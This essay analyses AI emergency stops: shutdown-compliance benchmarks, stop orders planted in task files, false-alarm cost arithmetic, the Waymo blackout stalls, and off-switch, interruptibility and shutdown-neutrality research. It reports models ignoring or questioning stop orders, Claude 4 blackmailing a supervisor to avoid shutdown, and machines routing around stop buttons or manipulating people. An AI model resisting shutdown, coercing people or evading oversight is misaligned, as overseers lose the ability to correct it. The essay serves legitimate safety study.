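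The timing of the stop order also mattered, but its effect differed between benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, non-compliance rose from 0.3 per cent near the start of a recording to 1.2 per cent near the end, where models more often claimed that they had nearly finished. On Terminal-Bench 2, non-compliance was lowest near the end, mainly because Qwen 3.8 27B questioned the order less often by then.

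Instructions can also lead a model to continue a task it should stop. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents abandon an analysis when a prerequisite has failed. Explicit permission to stop raised GPT-6 Astra's correct stops from 23 to 79 per cent but cut its correct continuations from 82 to 67 per cent.

Over half of the non-compliant replies on SWE-bench Verified gave no reason, and the reasons given in the others may not be the real causes. On Terminal-Bench 2, for example, some replies expressed doubt about who sent the stop instruction. Most of these came from Qwen 3.8 27B, and few followed a signature check, although one was available and would have resolved the doubt. If doubt about the sender was the real reason the model continued, it probably would have checked.

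On Terminal-Bench 2, Qwen 3.8 27B disobeyed 1.8 per cent of the time when it received confirmation of the stop order and 28.7 per cent of the time when it did not. The check may resolve the model's uncertainty. Another possible explanation is that the model, which chose when to check, did so mostly in runs where it was already likely to stop. On SWE-chat, it disobeyed 5.4 per cent of the orders it had confirmed, so a valid signature does not guarantee a stop.

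Operators also cannot rely on receiving an explicit refusal when a model does not stop. Only 17 per cent of the non-compliant replies on SWE-bench Verified, and 29 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2, used the commands provided to postpone or refuse the stop. Most of the rest simply contained the next command for the task, so an alarm that reacted only to explicit refusals would have missed them.

### Orders without an emergency

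None of the agents in these experiments was doing anything that called for an emergency stop. They were solving maths problems, checking a server or fixing software, usually sensibly, when an order to stop arrived for some outside reason. The results therefore show how often a working agent accepts an interruption. In Carey's game, by contrast, the machines that receive stop orders are faulty, and the same fault makes them disobey.

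A faulty agent may stop more readily than the models in these tests if it has merely overlooked some damage, and less readily if it is wrong about what counts as damage. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only goals given in the agent's instructions, not goals it might have picked up in training. They suggest repeating the test on models deliberately trained to have bad goals.

ShutdownMod also begins when the order arrives, so an agent that prevented people from ever sending one would get a perfect score. This is plausible, given an experiment by Lynch and colleagues that Thorstad describes. Claude 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at five o'clock and was having an affair, and it threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

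Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Biyani and colleagues had two other language models estimate the probability that a transcript came from an evaluation. The average estimate for the SWE-chat recordings rose from 0.43 before the stop order to 0.79 with it, so the order made the conversation look more like a test. Transcripts of actual use from a reference collection scored a similar 0.81, while the two benchmarks scored 0.95 or more. SWE-chat is therefore probably more realistic than the benchmarks, but the estimates do not show whether the tested models recognised a test.

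### Genuine and planted orders

Biyani and colleagues first sent the same six orders as plain text, without signatures, on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2. Non-compliance was much higher than with signatures, and reached 47.5 per cent for Qwen 3.8 27B on Terminal-Bench 2. Part of the increase comes from the scoring, because a reply that registered no decision counted as non-compliant in these runs but not in the main ones. If every order that didn't produce a valid stop counts as a failure in both versions, the average failure rate across the models was about 17 per cent without signatures and 10 per cent with them on Terminal-Bench 2, and about 7 and 3 per cent on SWE-bench Verified.

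On Terminal-Bench 2, by contrast, DeepSeek V4 Pro failed to produce a valid stop for 7 per cent of the plain orders and 28 per cent of the signed ones. Most of the failures on signed orders were replies that registered no decision. This may be because the signature check gives the agent another step and a more complicated set of possible answers.

The researchers also hid orders to stop in material that the agents read during Terminal-Bench 2 tasks, such as data files and program code. An agent should ignore these orders because anyone might have put them there, so stopping for one is a false alarm. Fable 5 stopped for only 1 of 32 planted orders but missed 23 per cent of the genuine ones, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32 but missed only 4 per cent. Biyani and colleagues conclude that, without a way to check the sender, agents trade one kind of error for the other.

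The comparison makes the trade look steeper than it was. All the planted orders used the wording about a human overseer and an emergency halt, whereas the rates for genuine orders are averages over six wordings. With the overseer wording alone, the results on Terminal-Bench 2 were:

| Model | Genuine orders missed, all six wordings | Genuine orders missed, overseer wording | Stops for planted orders |
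|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 47.5% | 18% | 0 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 23.0% | 4% | 1 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 29.1% | 0% | 5 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6.7% | 0% | 5 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 3.7% | 0% | 12 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 7.3% | 0% | 15 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0% | 0% | 26 of 32 |

On the same wording, Fable 5 obeyed 96 per cent of the genuine orders and ignored all but one of the planted ones. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro obeyed every genuine order and ignored most of the planted ones. These models could evidently tell the two apart fairly well without a signature, perhaps because genuine orders arrived in a message and planted ones were inside a file. Some of the trade-off remains, since the two models that obeyed the fewest planted orders, Qwen 3.8 27B and Fable 5, were also the only ones to miss any genuine orders. Each model received about 50 genuine orders, so Fable 5 missed two.

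Fable 5 stopped much less reliably with other wordings, failing to stop for 28 per cent of the plain requests and 70 per cent of the budget warnings on Terminal-Bench 2. An operator who knew this would choose the overseer wording, but an attacker could learn it too and copy it into a message to make the agent stop at any time.

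## Whether it is safer to stop too often than too rarely

A model that obeys every stop order will also obey those planted by attackers, but if it doubts every order, it will miss some genuine ones. Designers of automatic detectors also have to choose which error to risk, because a more sensitive detector catches more emergencies but raises more false alarms.

People often argue that a safeguard should lean towards stopping, because a false alarm only wastes some work, whereas a missed emergency may kill someone or destroy records that nobody can restore. This is correct if false alarms do little harm and stopping does prevent the loss. How far the safeguard should lean depends on how likely and how harmful each kind of error is, and some of these quantities can change once the safeguard is in use.

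### The threshold for stopping

Let *c* now stand for the cost of a false alarm, and *L* for the loss from a missed emergency. Suppose that the probability of an emergency is *p*. If the machine carries on, the expected loss is *pL*. If it stops, the stop is wasted only when there is no emergency, so the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*c*. Stopping is therefore better when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*, which is the same as

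*p* > *c* / (*c* + *L*)

When the company's agent clears duplicates out of the customer database, a needless stop might take up one hour of an engineer's time, and a missed emergency might take 1,000 hours to repair. The threshold for stopping would then be a 1 in 1,001 chance of an emergency, or about 0.1 per cent, so the agent should stop even when it is 99.8 per cent sure that nothing is wrong.

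The rule assumes that stopping prevents the whole loss. If half the damage is already done when the alarm goes off, a stop can save only 500 hours, and the threshold doubles to about 0.2 per cent.

In practice, designers often have to choose between detectors. Suppose that the agent runs for 10,000 hours and that one of those hours is an emergency. With *c* at 1, two possible detectors compare as follows:

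| | Sensitive detector | Strict detector |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catching the emergency | 99% | 60% |
| False alarms, as a share of normal hours | 1% | 0.01% |
| Expected number of false alarms | 100 | 1 |
| Expected cost if *L* = 1,000 | 110 | 401 |
| Expected cost if *L* = 100 | 101 | 41 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 1% | 38% |

With *L* at 1,000, the sensitive detector's loss is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 from missed emergencies and 100 from false alarms. The strict detector's loss is 400 from missed emergencies and 1 from false alarms. Their total losses are equal when *L* is about 254. Below that, the strict detector has the lower total loss, even though it misses four emergencies in ten.

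The threshold rule leads to the same figure. If the sensitive detector goes off whenever the strict one does, its extra alarms are 99 false ones and, on average, 0.39 real ones. About 0.39 per cent of them are real, so stopping for one is worthwhile only if *L* is at least 254 times *c*. With *L* at 100, the company would do slightly better with no detector than with the sensitive one, because never stopping would cost 100.

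Some people regard the loss from a catastrophe as practically infinite. The threshold then falls to zero, and the machine should never run. A large finite loss can have the same effect. When the sensitive detector stays silent for an hour, there is still about a one in a million chance that the hour is the emergency, so if *L* is more than about a million, the company should not run the agent with this detector, even without an alarm.

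### How process plants make the choice

Refineries and chemical plants have automatic systems that shut equipment down when a measurement, such as the pressure in a tank, gets too high. A sensor takes the reading, a controller compares it with a limit, and a valve or switch shuts the equipment down. In *Safety Instrumented Systems*, Lundteigen (2026) explains that engineers commonly make these devices fail-safe, so that they move to their safe position if they lose power or a signal. A shutdown valve can contain a compressed spring that closes it when the power fails. A transmitter that detects an internal fault can send a reading outside the valid range, which marks the measurement as unreliable.

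A plant with fail-safe devices will also stop when a fuse blows. Lundteigen accepts these extra stops as a consequence of putting safety before production.

Engineers also decide how many sensors or controllers must signal an emergency before the plant stops. In a one-out-of-two arrangement, either of two channels can stop it. GlobalSpec's *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification* describes wiring the outputs of two controllers in series in a circuit that has to stay energised, so that either controller can break it. The system misses an emergency only if both controllers fail dangerously, but a false alarm in either one stops the plant. In a two-out-of-three arrangement, the plant stops only when at least two of the three channels signal an emergency.

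Suppose that each channel misses 1 per cent of emergencies and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of normal hours, and that the channels fail independently. If *m* is one channel's probability of missing an emergency, a one-out-of-two system misses with probability *m*². A two-out-of-three system misses if at least two channels do, which has a probability of 3*m*²(1 − *m*) + *m*³. The same reasoning gives the false alarms. Over 10,000 hours with one emergency, and with *L* at 1,000, the results are:

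| Arrangement | Emergencies missed | False alarms in normal hours | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1% | 1% | 110 |
| One out of two | 0.01% | 1.99% | 199 |
| Two out of two | 1.99% | 0.01% | 21 |
| Two out of three | 0.03% | 0.03% | 3.3 |

The one-out-of-two system almost eliminates missed emergencies, but it does worse overall than a single channel because it nearly doubles the false alarms. A two-out-of-three system makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single channel. In this example, one out of two is better than two out of three only if *L* exceeds about a million. Designers who can add another independent source of evidence may therefore gain more from doing so than from lowering the threshold.

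The channels have to be independent, however. Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, gives the rate of false trips in a two-out-of-three system as

6(1 − β)²λ²*T* + βλ

where λ is the rate for one channel, *T* is the average repair time and β is the share of false trips with a common cause. If each channel trips falsely once in ten years, repairs take three days and β is 5 per cent, the system trips falsely about once in 180 years. Common causes account for more than nine-tenths of those trips. If β were 100 per cent, the system would trip as often as a single channel. Three copies of one language model would probably be closer to this second case, so a vote among them would add little.

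Process engineers recognise that false alarms have drawbacks. Ye notes that the industry's main standard requires designers to set a maximum rate of false trips for every safety function, although they often overlook this requirement. Lundteigen warns that a system built to the highest reliability level may stop production more often, which has side effects. When one channel in a two-out-of-three system fails, however, the remaining two can switch to one-out-of-two voting, which makes a stop more likely until someone repairs the third.

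### When a stop does harm

For some systems, stopping is itself dangerous. Lundteigen's examples include a nuclear plant, which has to keep its cooling water running, an aircraft, which has to fly on to an airport, and some chemical plants, which have to continue until a reaction is complete. Lundteigen also cites the airbag, which can make the driver lose control if it opens for no reason. If no single state is safe in every situation, Lundteigen recommends choosing the one that is safe in the most critical mode of operation.

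A car that is unsure at a junction seems to be an easier case, because it can wait. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in the city, had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. In some cases, though, a car would request a remote operator's confirmation that it could go, and wait for an answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company had introduced these checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars.

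According to Waymo's filing to California's Public Utilities Commission (Waymo, 2026), the first signals failed at about noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 3 pm Waymo began recalling some cars because of power cuts at its own facilities. At about 5 pm the number of requests from the cars rose far above normal, and operators took longer to answer. Some cars stood at dark junctions while they waited, which added to the congestion. At about 5.55 pm Waymo suspended its service and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back to the depot.

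Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that fell under the regulator's definition of a car that cannot proceed without outside help. After over 96 per cent of these stops, the car drove on autonomously. People had to retrieve the car after the others. The filing does not include the number of false alarms. Some stops were unrelated to dark signals, and Waymo says only an expert review of each stop could establish whether the car had needed help.

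The SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported the consequences after a public hearing in March 2026. At least three Waymo cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire itself. The authority also says more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it seems to have confused the number of stops with the number of cars. According to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, emergency staff once waited on hold for 53 minutes before they reached the company.

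By Waymo's count, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The confirmation checks had worked in smaller outages, but they caused trouble when many cars became unsure at the same time. Suppose operators can answer 10 requests a minute and the cars send 15. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait 15 minutes. These numbers are illustrative because Waymo declined to tell the hearing how many operators it has.

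The threshold rule uses a fixed *c*, but in the blackout the harm from one stop depended on how many other cars had stopped. Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and technology, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. If the harm from a needless stop is 1 on an ordinary day and 50 when it blocks an ambulance, then with *L* at 1,000 the threshold rises from 0.1 per cent to almost 5 per cent. A car that assesses only its own junction cannot account for this.

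Waymo has since set up an alert for sudden surges in requests. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there have more information and send fewer requests. This extra information is a better remedy than raising the threshold because it can reduce false alarms without making the cars less careful. But it helps only in emergencies the company has prepared for. *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (Roy, 2025) quotes Koopman as saying that the same failure in an earthquake "would have been a problem".

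### People who bypass the alarm or set it off

Frequent false trips can also make a plant less safe. According to Ye, operators lose trust in a safety function that keeps stopping the process needlessly, and they may bypass it temporarily or permanently. Somebody also has to investigate each trip and restart the process, which creates more opportunities for human error. Ye gives no figures for either effect, but the worked example can show how large the effect of bypassing would have to be to matter.

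An emergency stop takes effect without anyone's agreement, so people cannot ignore it as they might ignore a car alarm, but someone has to decide when to restart the agent. With the sensitive detector, about 100 out of every 101 stops are false. An engineer who restarts the agent after a quick glance will be right 99 per cent of the time, and may go for years without a reason to look harder. With *L* at 1,000, the sensitive detector becomes worse than the strict one if engineers restart the agent during more than 29 per cent of the real emergencies it catches. This assumes that they check the strict detector's stops properly, which is plausible because more than a third of those are real. If they disconnect the sensitive detector, the expected loss is 1,000.

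Designers react to false alarms as well. Uber made its test car wait a second before emergency braking to avoid needless braking. A detector that goes off too often can therefore lead people to build a safeguard that acts too late.

The calculation also assumes that false alarms happen by accident. If an outsider could set off the sensitive detector but not the strict one, about 290 extra stops in 10,000 hours, or one every 34 hours, would eliminate the sensitive detector's advantage at *L* = 1,000. A single stop could do considerable damage if the outsider chose the moment, such as just before the billing program sent out its invoices.

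An outsider has to get into a factory to press the stop button on a machine, but can send text to an AI agent with almost no effort. One model in ShutdownMod obeyed most of the planted orders. Signatures can keep strangers from issuing stop orders, but they do not protect a self-stop, which responds to whatever the machine detects. If a driverless car stops for every object it cannot identify, anyone can halt it with a cardboard cut-out it does not recognize. A low threshold for stopping is therefore safest where outsiders have little control over what the detector receives.

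### Graded stops

A stop can be partial. If the first response to an alarm is mild, *c* is smaller, and the machine can reasonably respond to weaker signs of trouble. Offshore oil and gas platforms work this way. As Lundteigen describes them, the ordinary control system deals with small disturbances. If the pressure passes a limit, a separate system closes valves and stops machinery around the affected equipment but leaves the electricity on. The emergency shutdown system handles worse events and has several levels. It can shut down the main power supply, and at the highest level the crew prepare to leave the platform. Each level also triggers the ones below it.

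The database agent could likewise suspend its deletions and continue its other work. If each false alarm then causes a loss of 0.1 instead of 1, the sensitive detector's 100 false alarms cause a loss of 10. With *L* at 100, its total loss falls from 101 to 11, well below the strict detector's 41, and the break-even point falls from 254 to about 23.

These figures assume that the mild stop prevents as much harm as a full one. If it prevents only 80 per cent of the loss, perhaps because other programs keep using the damaged records, the cost at *L* = 1,000 is 218, compared with 110 for a full stop. A mild stop is then better only when losses are moderate or a full stop can follow quickly.

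*AI Kill Switches*, a guide for policymakers by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, applies the idea to AI systems in general. The possible measures range from blocking one network address to disconnecting a data centre. Broader measures can do more collateral damage, so the guide suggests looking for the least disruptive one that will halt the incident. Stopping an agent that has escaped from a contained environment without its operator's knowledge may require several broad measures together.

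To choose well, people first have to find out where the incident is coming from, which measure would end it and who controls that measure, and this takes time. ISO's rule for factory machines avoids the delay by requiring that nobody have to think about the effects before pressing the stop button.

If the machine chooses which grade of stop to use, the stop again depends on its judgement, as it did when the Cruise car pulled over instead of staying where it was. Designers can leave the machine less to decide by fixing the order of the stops in advance. For example, every alarm could trigger the mild stop, followed a minute later by the full stop unless a person cancelled it.

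### Shutdown-seeking AI

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) take the preference for stopping to its extreme by proposing AI systems whose only final goal is to be shut down. Such a system would lose nothing by stopping, so it would stop whenever it could, whatever the probability of an emergency. To get any work out of it, designers would block its access to the off switch until it had finished its tasks.

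In one of Goldstein and Robinson's examples, the shutdown button is in a safe that the system can open only by cracking cryptographic codes. As long as the system cannot hack, it works for people in return for access to the button. If it learns to hack, it opens the safe and shuts itself down, whereas another system might have used the same skill against people. Goldstein and Robinson call this a tripwire because the system halts itself when it acquires a dangerous ability.

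They also argue that shutdown is an easier goal to specify than human flourishing. Developers could define it as computing use below a certain level, and reward the system in training each time it pressed a shutdown button. The system also cannot pursue this goal to excess, because it can do nothing further once it has shut down. A system that has to make a thousand paperclips, by contrast, may keep making and counting them to be more certain of success. Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge that the training could go wrong, because the system might come to value pressing the button for its own sake and disconnect the button so that it could keep pressing it.

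Soares and colleagues had ruled out shutdown-seeking systems because they would have an incentive to manipulate people into stopping them. A reader of the draft that Goldstein and Robinson posted online took the objection further, arguing that because people switch off a system that does harm, a shutdown-seeking system has a reason to do harm whenever that is easier than its task. Another reader suggested that people should promise to switch the system off as soon as it made a plausible threat. The first reader replied that threats are riskier for ordinary systems. A system that threatens people in order to make staples risks being switched off before it has made any, while a shutdown-seeking system achieves its goal by being switched off.

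In the draft, Goldstein and Robinson answered that successful manipulation would do no significant harm, because its only result would be a shutdown. This overlooks any damage the system does to bring about the shutdown. The published paper treats manipulation as a problem in the design of the system's surroundings, and proposes a "slow shutdown" for a system that misbehaves. People would reduce its computing power until it could no longer manipulate anyone, without switching it off completely. Misbehaviour would then be a slower route to its goal than honest work.

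The incentive could work even if people sometimes gave in. Suppose honest work leads to shutdown after 100 hours, a slow shutdown after misbehaviour takes 1,000 hours, and the system tries to minimise its expected wait. Misbehaviour shortens that wait only if people respond by switching the system off at once more than 90 per cent of the time. If the slow shutdown takes 200 hours, the figure is 50 per cent. But the plan requires people to be able to cut the system's computing power quickly, whatever it is doing. If they can do that, they already have a stop that does not depend on the system's goal.

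Goldstein and Robinson argue that a decisive objection would have to show that nobody can design a suitable environment, and they leave open whether that is true for a superintelligent system. They also accept that a dangerous system could pretend to be safe during tests, and that a shutdown-seeking system might resist attempts to change its goal.

Another weakness of the tripwire as an emergency stop is that it responds to new abilities, not to mistakes. Suppose the company gave its database agent the goal of being shut down and arranged to shut it down once the duplicates were gone. If the agent mistook relatives' records for duplicates, it would delete them as fast as it could. Stopping earlier would also satisfy its goal, but the agent is useful only because it can't shut itself down, and the same restriction prevents it from stopping when it is wrong.

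### A machine that is certain nothing is wrong

A low threshold helps only if the system has at least a small doubt when something goes wrong. The database agent has none, because every deletion is correct under its own rule. If it puts the probability of an emergency at zero, it will keep deleting under any threshold above zero.

Suppose that some faults hide the emergency from both detectors in the worked example, and that the detectors otherwise perform as before. With *L* at 1,000, the expected costs are:

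| Share of emergencies that the fault hides | Sensitive detector | Strict detector | No detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 110 | 401 | 1,000 |
| 50% | 605 | 701 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 1,001 | 941 | 1,000 |

When the fault hides half of all emergencies, the sensitive detector is still the better of the two, but its advantage shrinks from 291 to 96. When the fault hides 90 per cent, the sensitive detector does slightly worse than having no detector, because it stops the machine unnecessarily 100 times and still misses nine emergencies in ten. An even lower threshold would add more false alarms and catch none of the hidden emergencies.

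## Stops that do not ask the machine

An agent that is certain nothing is wrong will not stop itself, and it may explain away an order to stop. Designers can instead build an override, a stop that takes effect regardless of what the machine's decision procedure concludes. The hard-coded stop in Carey's game was an override, and it worked even when the machine's formula had a sign error. But a machine may have reason to avoid an override, and somebody or something outside the machine still has to notice the emergency.

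### The verified module

Carey wants a shutdown module so small and simple that engineers can check its code rigorously. He sets three requirements for the system around it:

1. The module watches for stop orders and can override the system's actions.
2. The system has no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module.
3. The system has some small incentive to keep the module.

All three should hold even if the rest of the system contains large errors.

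For the agent that clears duplicates out of the customer database, the module could be a short program that sits between the agent and the database. It passes on the agent's commands until an engineer sets a stop flag, and then blocks them. It does not need to identify duplicates. Engineers could plausibly prove that no command gets through once the flag is set, because the program has only two ways to behave. Nobody can do the same for the judgement of a language model with billions of parameters. The proof would cover only the module, so the stop would still depend on the processor running the module, the engineer's access to the flag, and the agent having no other connection to the database.

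The first requirement is an ordinary engineering problem. The second and third are harder because they concern the machine's incentives, which may themselves be faulty. Carey thinks it "quite feasible" to describe a system that meets all three, but he does not describe one.

### Power, network, watchdog and keep-alive signal

Some overrides need no access to the AI system's software at all. Each has its own dependencies and blind spots:

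| Method | What still has to work | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting the power | Someone who notices the emergency, knows where the system is running and can reach every supply, including backup batteries | Copies elsewhere, and commands that other machines have already received |
| Cutting the network | Someone who notices, and a complete list of the system's connections | Harm that the system can do through equipment on its own side of the cut |
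| Watchdog timer | A separate timer and its connection to the switch | Any fault that leaves the machine running smoothly |
| Keep-alive signal | A receiver in every machine, and someone who decides to stop sending | Any emergency that the sender does not notice, and machines without a receiver |

A company that controls the servers running a model may be able to stop it by cutting their power or their network connection. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, a *Scientific American* article from September 2026, Hall quotes Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, as saying that a local cut-off is probably technically trivial, but that doing the same worldwide would be "an almost impossible thing to do". Cutting the power erases whatever the database agent's server held in working memory, while cutting only the network stops the agent from deleting anything more and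 still lets engineers examine what it was doing.

A watchdog timer is a countdown on a separate circuit. The machine's software has to reset it at regular intervals, perhaps once a second, and if the count reaches zero, the circuit restarts the machine or puts it in a safe state. This catches a program that has crashed or frozen. It would not catch the database agent, which keeps resetting the timer on time while it deletes the wrong records. Designers can make the reset depend on a further check, such as a limit on how many recent customers' records the agent has deleted, so that the watchdog also catches whatever that check detects.

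A system with a keep-alive signal runs only while messages keep arriving. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall that designers could build this into every data-centre chip. Each chip would operate only if it received a message every minute from "the authorities". The idea is not yet a product. Like a fail-safe valve in a process plant, the chip would stop if the signal failed, whereas a stop order lost in transit leaves a machine running.

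Halting chips whenever a message goes missing causes more false alarms. If a data centre has 100,000 chips, each expecting one message a minute, and 1 message in a million goes missing, one of them would halt needlessly about every ten minutes. If chips halted only after three missing messages in a row, and the losses were independent, this would almost never happen, but a real stop would take up to three minutes instead of one. A fault in the transmitter would still halt every chip at once. A second transmitter would guard against that, but the authorities would then have to silence both in an emergency.

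The keep-alive signal also carries no information about how the AI system is behaving. If a computer sends it automatically, it will keep arriving through any emergency until someone intervenes. Power cuts, network cuts and keep-alive signals therefore make a stop order hard to ignore, but they do not help anyone notice that one is needed.

### When the machine can avoid the button

In Carey's later games, the machine knows it must obey a stop order, but it can take a route that avoids the situation where the button works. A machine with the sign error takes that route, and the person's average result is negative again.

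The machine may avoid the stop button even if it predicts no justified stop. It assigns the risky plan an average value of 28, and its model includes people sometimes giving orders at random. If it puts the chance of a mistaken stop at 1 in 200, the button lowers the plan's expected value by 28/200 = 0.14, so the machine will take any detour around the button that lowers the value by less than that. The database agent could do something similar without touching the module, by choosing to run at night, when no engineer is there to set the flag.

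Designers might try to reward the machine for stopping. If the reward is large, a faulty machine lets people shut it down, but a sound one shuts down too, so people get no use from either. In 2010, Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a more careful reward scheme called utility indifference. The machine receives exactly as much reward for stopping as it would have expected from carrying on, so it has no incentive to cause or prevent a shutdown.

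Carey finds this brittle. In the example, a machine that stays within reach of the button now has an expected score of 28 whether or not anyone presses it. The machine stays if the detour would lower that score by 0.01. But if the detour would raise it by 0.01, perhaps because the machine can reuse the button's parts for something else, the machine leaves and people can no longer stop it.

The designers could raise the reward to match the best detour, but then the machine's options would be tied, and the theory would no longer predict what it will do. They could tell it to defer to the person in a tie. But its options would be tied whenever a stop was possible, so it would ask about everything, and there would be little point in giving it autonomy. Carey leaves the problem unresolved.

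An indifferent machine also has no reason to repair a broken button or to build one into the programs it creates. Carey's third requirement is meant to supply that reason. A bonus of 0.1 for keeping the module would outweigh a gain of 0.01 from dismantling it but not a gain of 1, so the designers would have to guess how large such gains might be.

### Keeping interruptions out of what the machine learns

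A machine can also learn by trial and error to avoid its stop button. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting a box indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and bring it in, so it gets no reward. Ignoring the walk to the door, the shutdowns reduce the average reward for carrying boxes to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay inside, even though its owners wanted it to carry boxes.

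Orseau and Armstrong call a robot safely interruptible if, after many interruptions, it still learns to act as though nobody would ever interrupt it again. They treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour instead of an event in its surroundings. While it lasts, the robot follows a substitute rule, such as standing still. The probability that it takes action *a* is

θ*I* × *q*(*a*) + (1 − θ*I*) × *p*(*a*)

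Here *p* is the robot's usual rule for choosing actions and *q* is the substitute rule. *I* is 1 when the operator calls for an interruption and 0 otherwise, and θ is the probability that the robot then switches to *q*.

Whether the robot learns to avoid interruptions depends on how it updates its estimates. Two classic methods are Q-learning, which values a step using the best action available afterwards, and Sarsa, which uses the action the robot actually takes next. Suppose that going outside leads to a spot where the best next action is worth 10 and standing still is worth 0, and that the robot counts the next action at 90 per cent of its value. If people interrupt the robot there half the time, making it stand still, Q-learning still values going outside at 0.9 × 10 = 9. Sarsa averages 9 and 0, which gives 4.5. If staying indoors is worth 6, the Sarsa robot stays indoors and the Q-learning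 robot goes out.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not. A small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too: its update uses an action drawn from the robot's usual policy instead of the action the interruption imposed. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the idea to groups of agents and describes the aim as learning how the environment works without learning the pattern of interruptions.

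A robot that always halts at a certain spot never learns what lies beyond it, so the proofs require θ to start below 1 and rise towards it. This means the robot sometimes ignores the button while it is learning. On one of the schedules that Orseau and Armstrong give, the button fails with probability *c*/√*n* on the *n*th visit to a place, where *c* is a number the designers choose between 0 and 1. With *c* at 1, the chance of failure is 1 in 10 on the hundredth visit and 1 in 100 on the ten-thousandth. A smaller *c* makes the button more reliable but gives the robot less chance to explore. Designers who want the button to work from the first press lose the proof that the robot will learn the best behaviour, which seems acceptable for an emergency stop.

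Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the designers have given the robot a correct reward function, but in an emergency that function may be what is wrong. A safely interruptible database agent would not learn to avoid the stop flag, but it also would not learn from being stopped, so it would go back to deleting relatives' records once someone restarted it. The off-switch game has the opposite weakness, because the machine treats a stop order as evidence and can therefore explain it away.

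It is unclear how much of this applies to language models. Developers often train them with methods that adjust the model's behaviour directly, and Orseau and Armstrong do not know whether such methods can be made safely interruptible as easily. A language model can also learn about off switches from its training text without ever having been interrupted. Orseau and Armstrong say that scheduled stops may need a completely different solution, because an agent due to go offline at 2 am should leave its work in good order and so has to take the interruption into account.

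### Agents with no preference about how long they run

Utility indifference is fragile because a tiny gain to either option breaks the tie. A lack of preference can survive such a gain. For example, someone torn between two careers is usually still torn if one turns out to pay £100 a year more. Thornley, whose theorem about shutdown buttons Thorstad disputes, wants agents to lack a preference in this way between shorter and longer runs.

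He calls the condition POST, for "preferences only between same-length trajectories". A trajectory is the whole sequence of what the agent does and what happens to it. A POST-agent that collects coins prefers three coins in five steps to two coins in five steps. It has no preference between a five-step run and a two-step run, however many coins each contains, so it has no reason to use resources to postpone its shutdown. This comes close to Carey's second requirement, even if the agent's other goals are wrong. A database agent with a wrong idea of what counts as a duplicate could still be neutral about when it stops, in which case it would do damage until someone stopped it but would not try to delay the stop.

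The training method, DReST ("discounted reward for same-length trajectories"), has the agent repeat a task several times and reduces its reward when it keeps choosing runs of the same length. In a simplified version, each repetition of a length cuts the reward for that length by a further 10 per cent. If the first run of either length earns 1, an agent that always chooses the long run collects about 6.5 over ten runs, while one that chooses each length five times collects about 8.2. An agent that cannot remember its earlier choices does best by picking a length at random.

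Researchers score the result in two ways. Neutrality measures how evenly the agent spreads its choices over the possible lengths. If *P*(*l*) is the probability of a run of length *l*, neutrality is

−Σ *P*(*l*) log₂ *P*(*l*)

With two lengths, an even split scores 1, a 90–10 split scores 0.47, and always choosing the same length scores 0. Usefulness is the share of available coins the agent collects, given the length of its run.

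Thornley et al., in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2025), trained simple agents in small grid worlds and found that they learned to be both useful and neutral. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the method to neural networks and language models. According to an online summary of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, their grid-world agents scored 11 or 18 per cent higher on usefulness than conventionally trained ones, depending on the learning algorithm. They also put two language models in an unfamiliar setting where a model could pay to influence when its shutdown happened:

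| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of prompts where this was the likeliest choice | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

The second row looks much better than the first, but an option can have a probability of 30 per cent without ever being the most likely one. Developers usually let a model sample from its options, and the Qwen model would then still give something up to influence its shutdown in nearly a third of cases. This is real progress for a first test on language models, but on its own it is far from what an emergency stop needs. Even a neutral agent needs an override, because an agent with no reason to resist a stop may still fail to carry it out.

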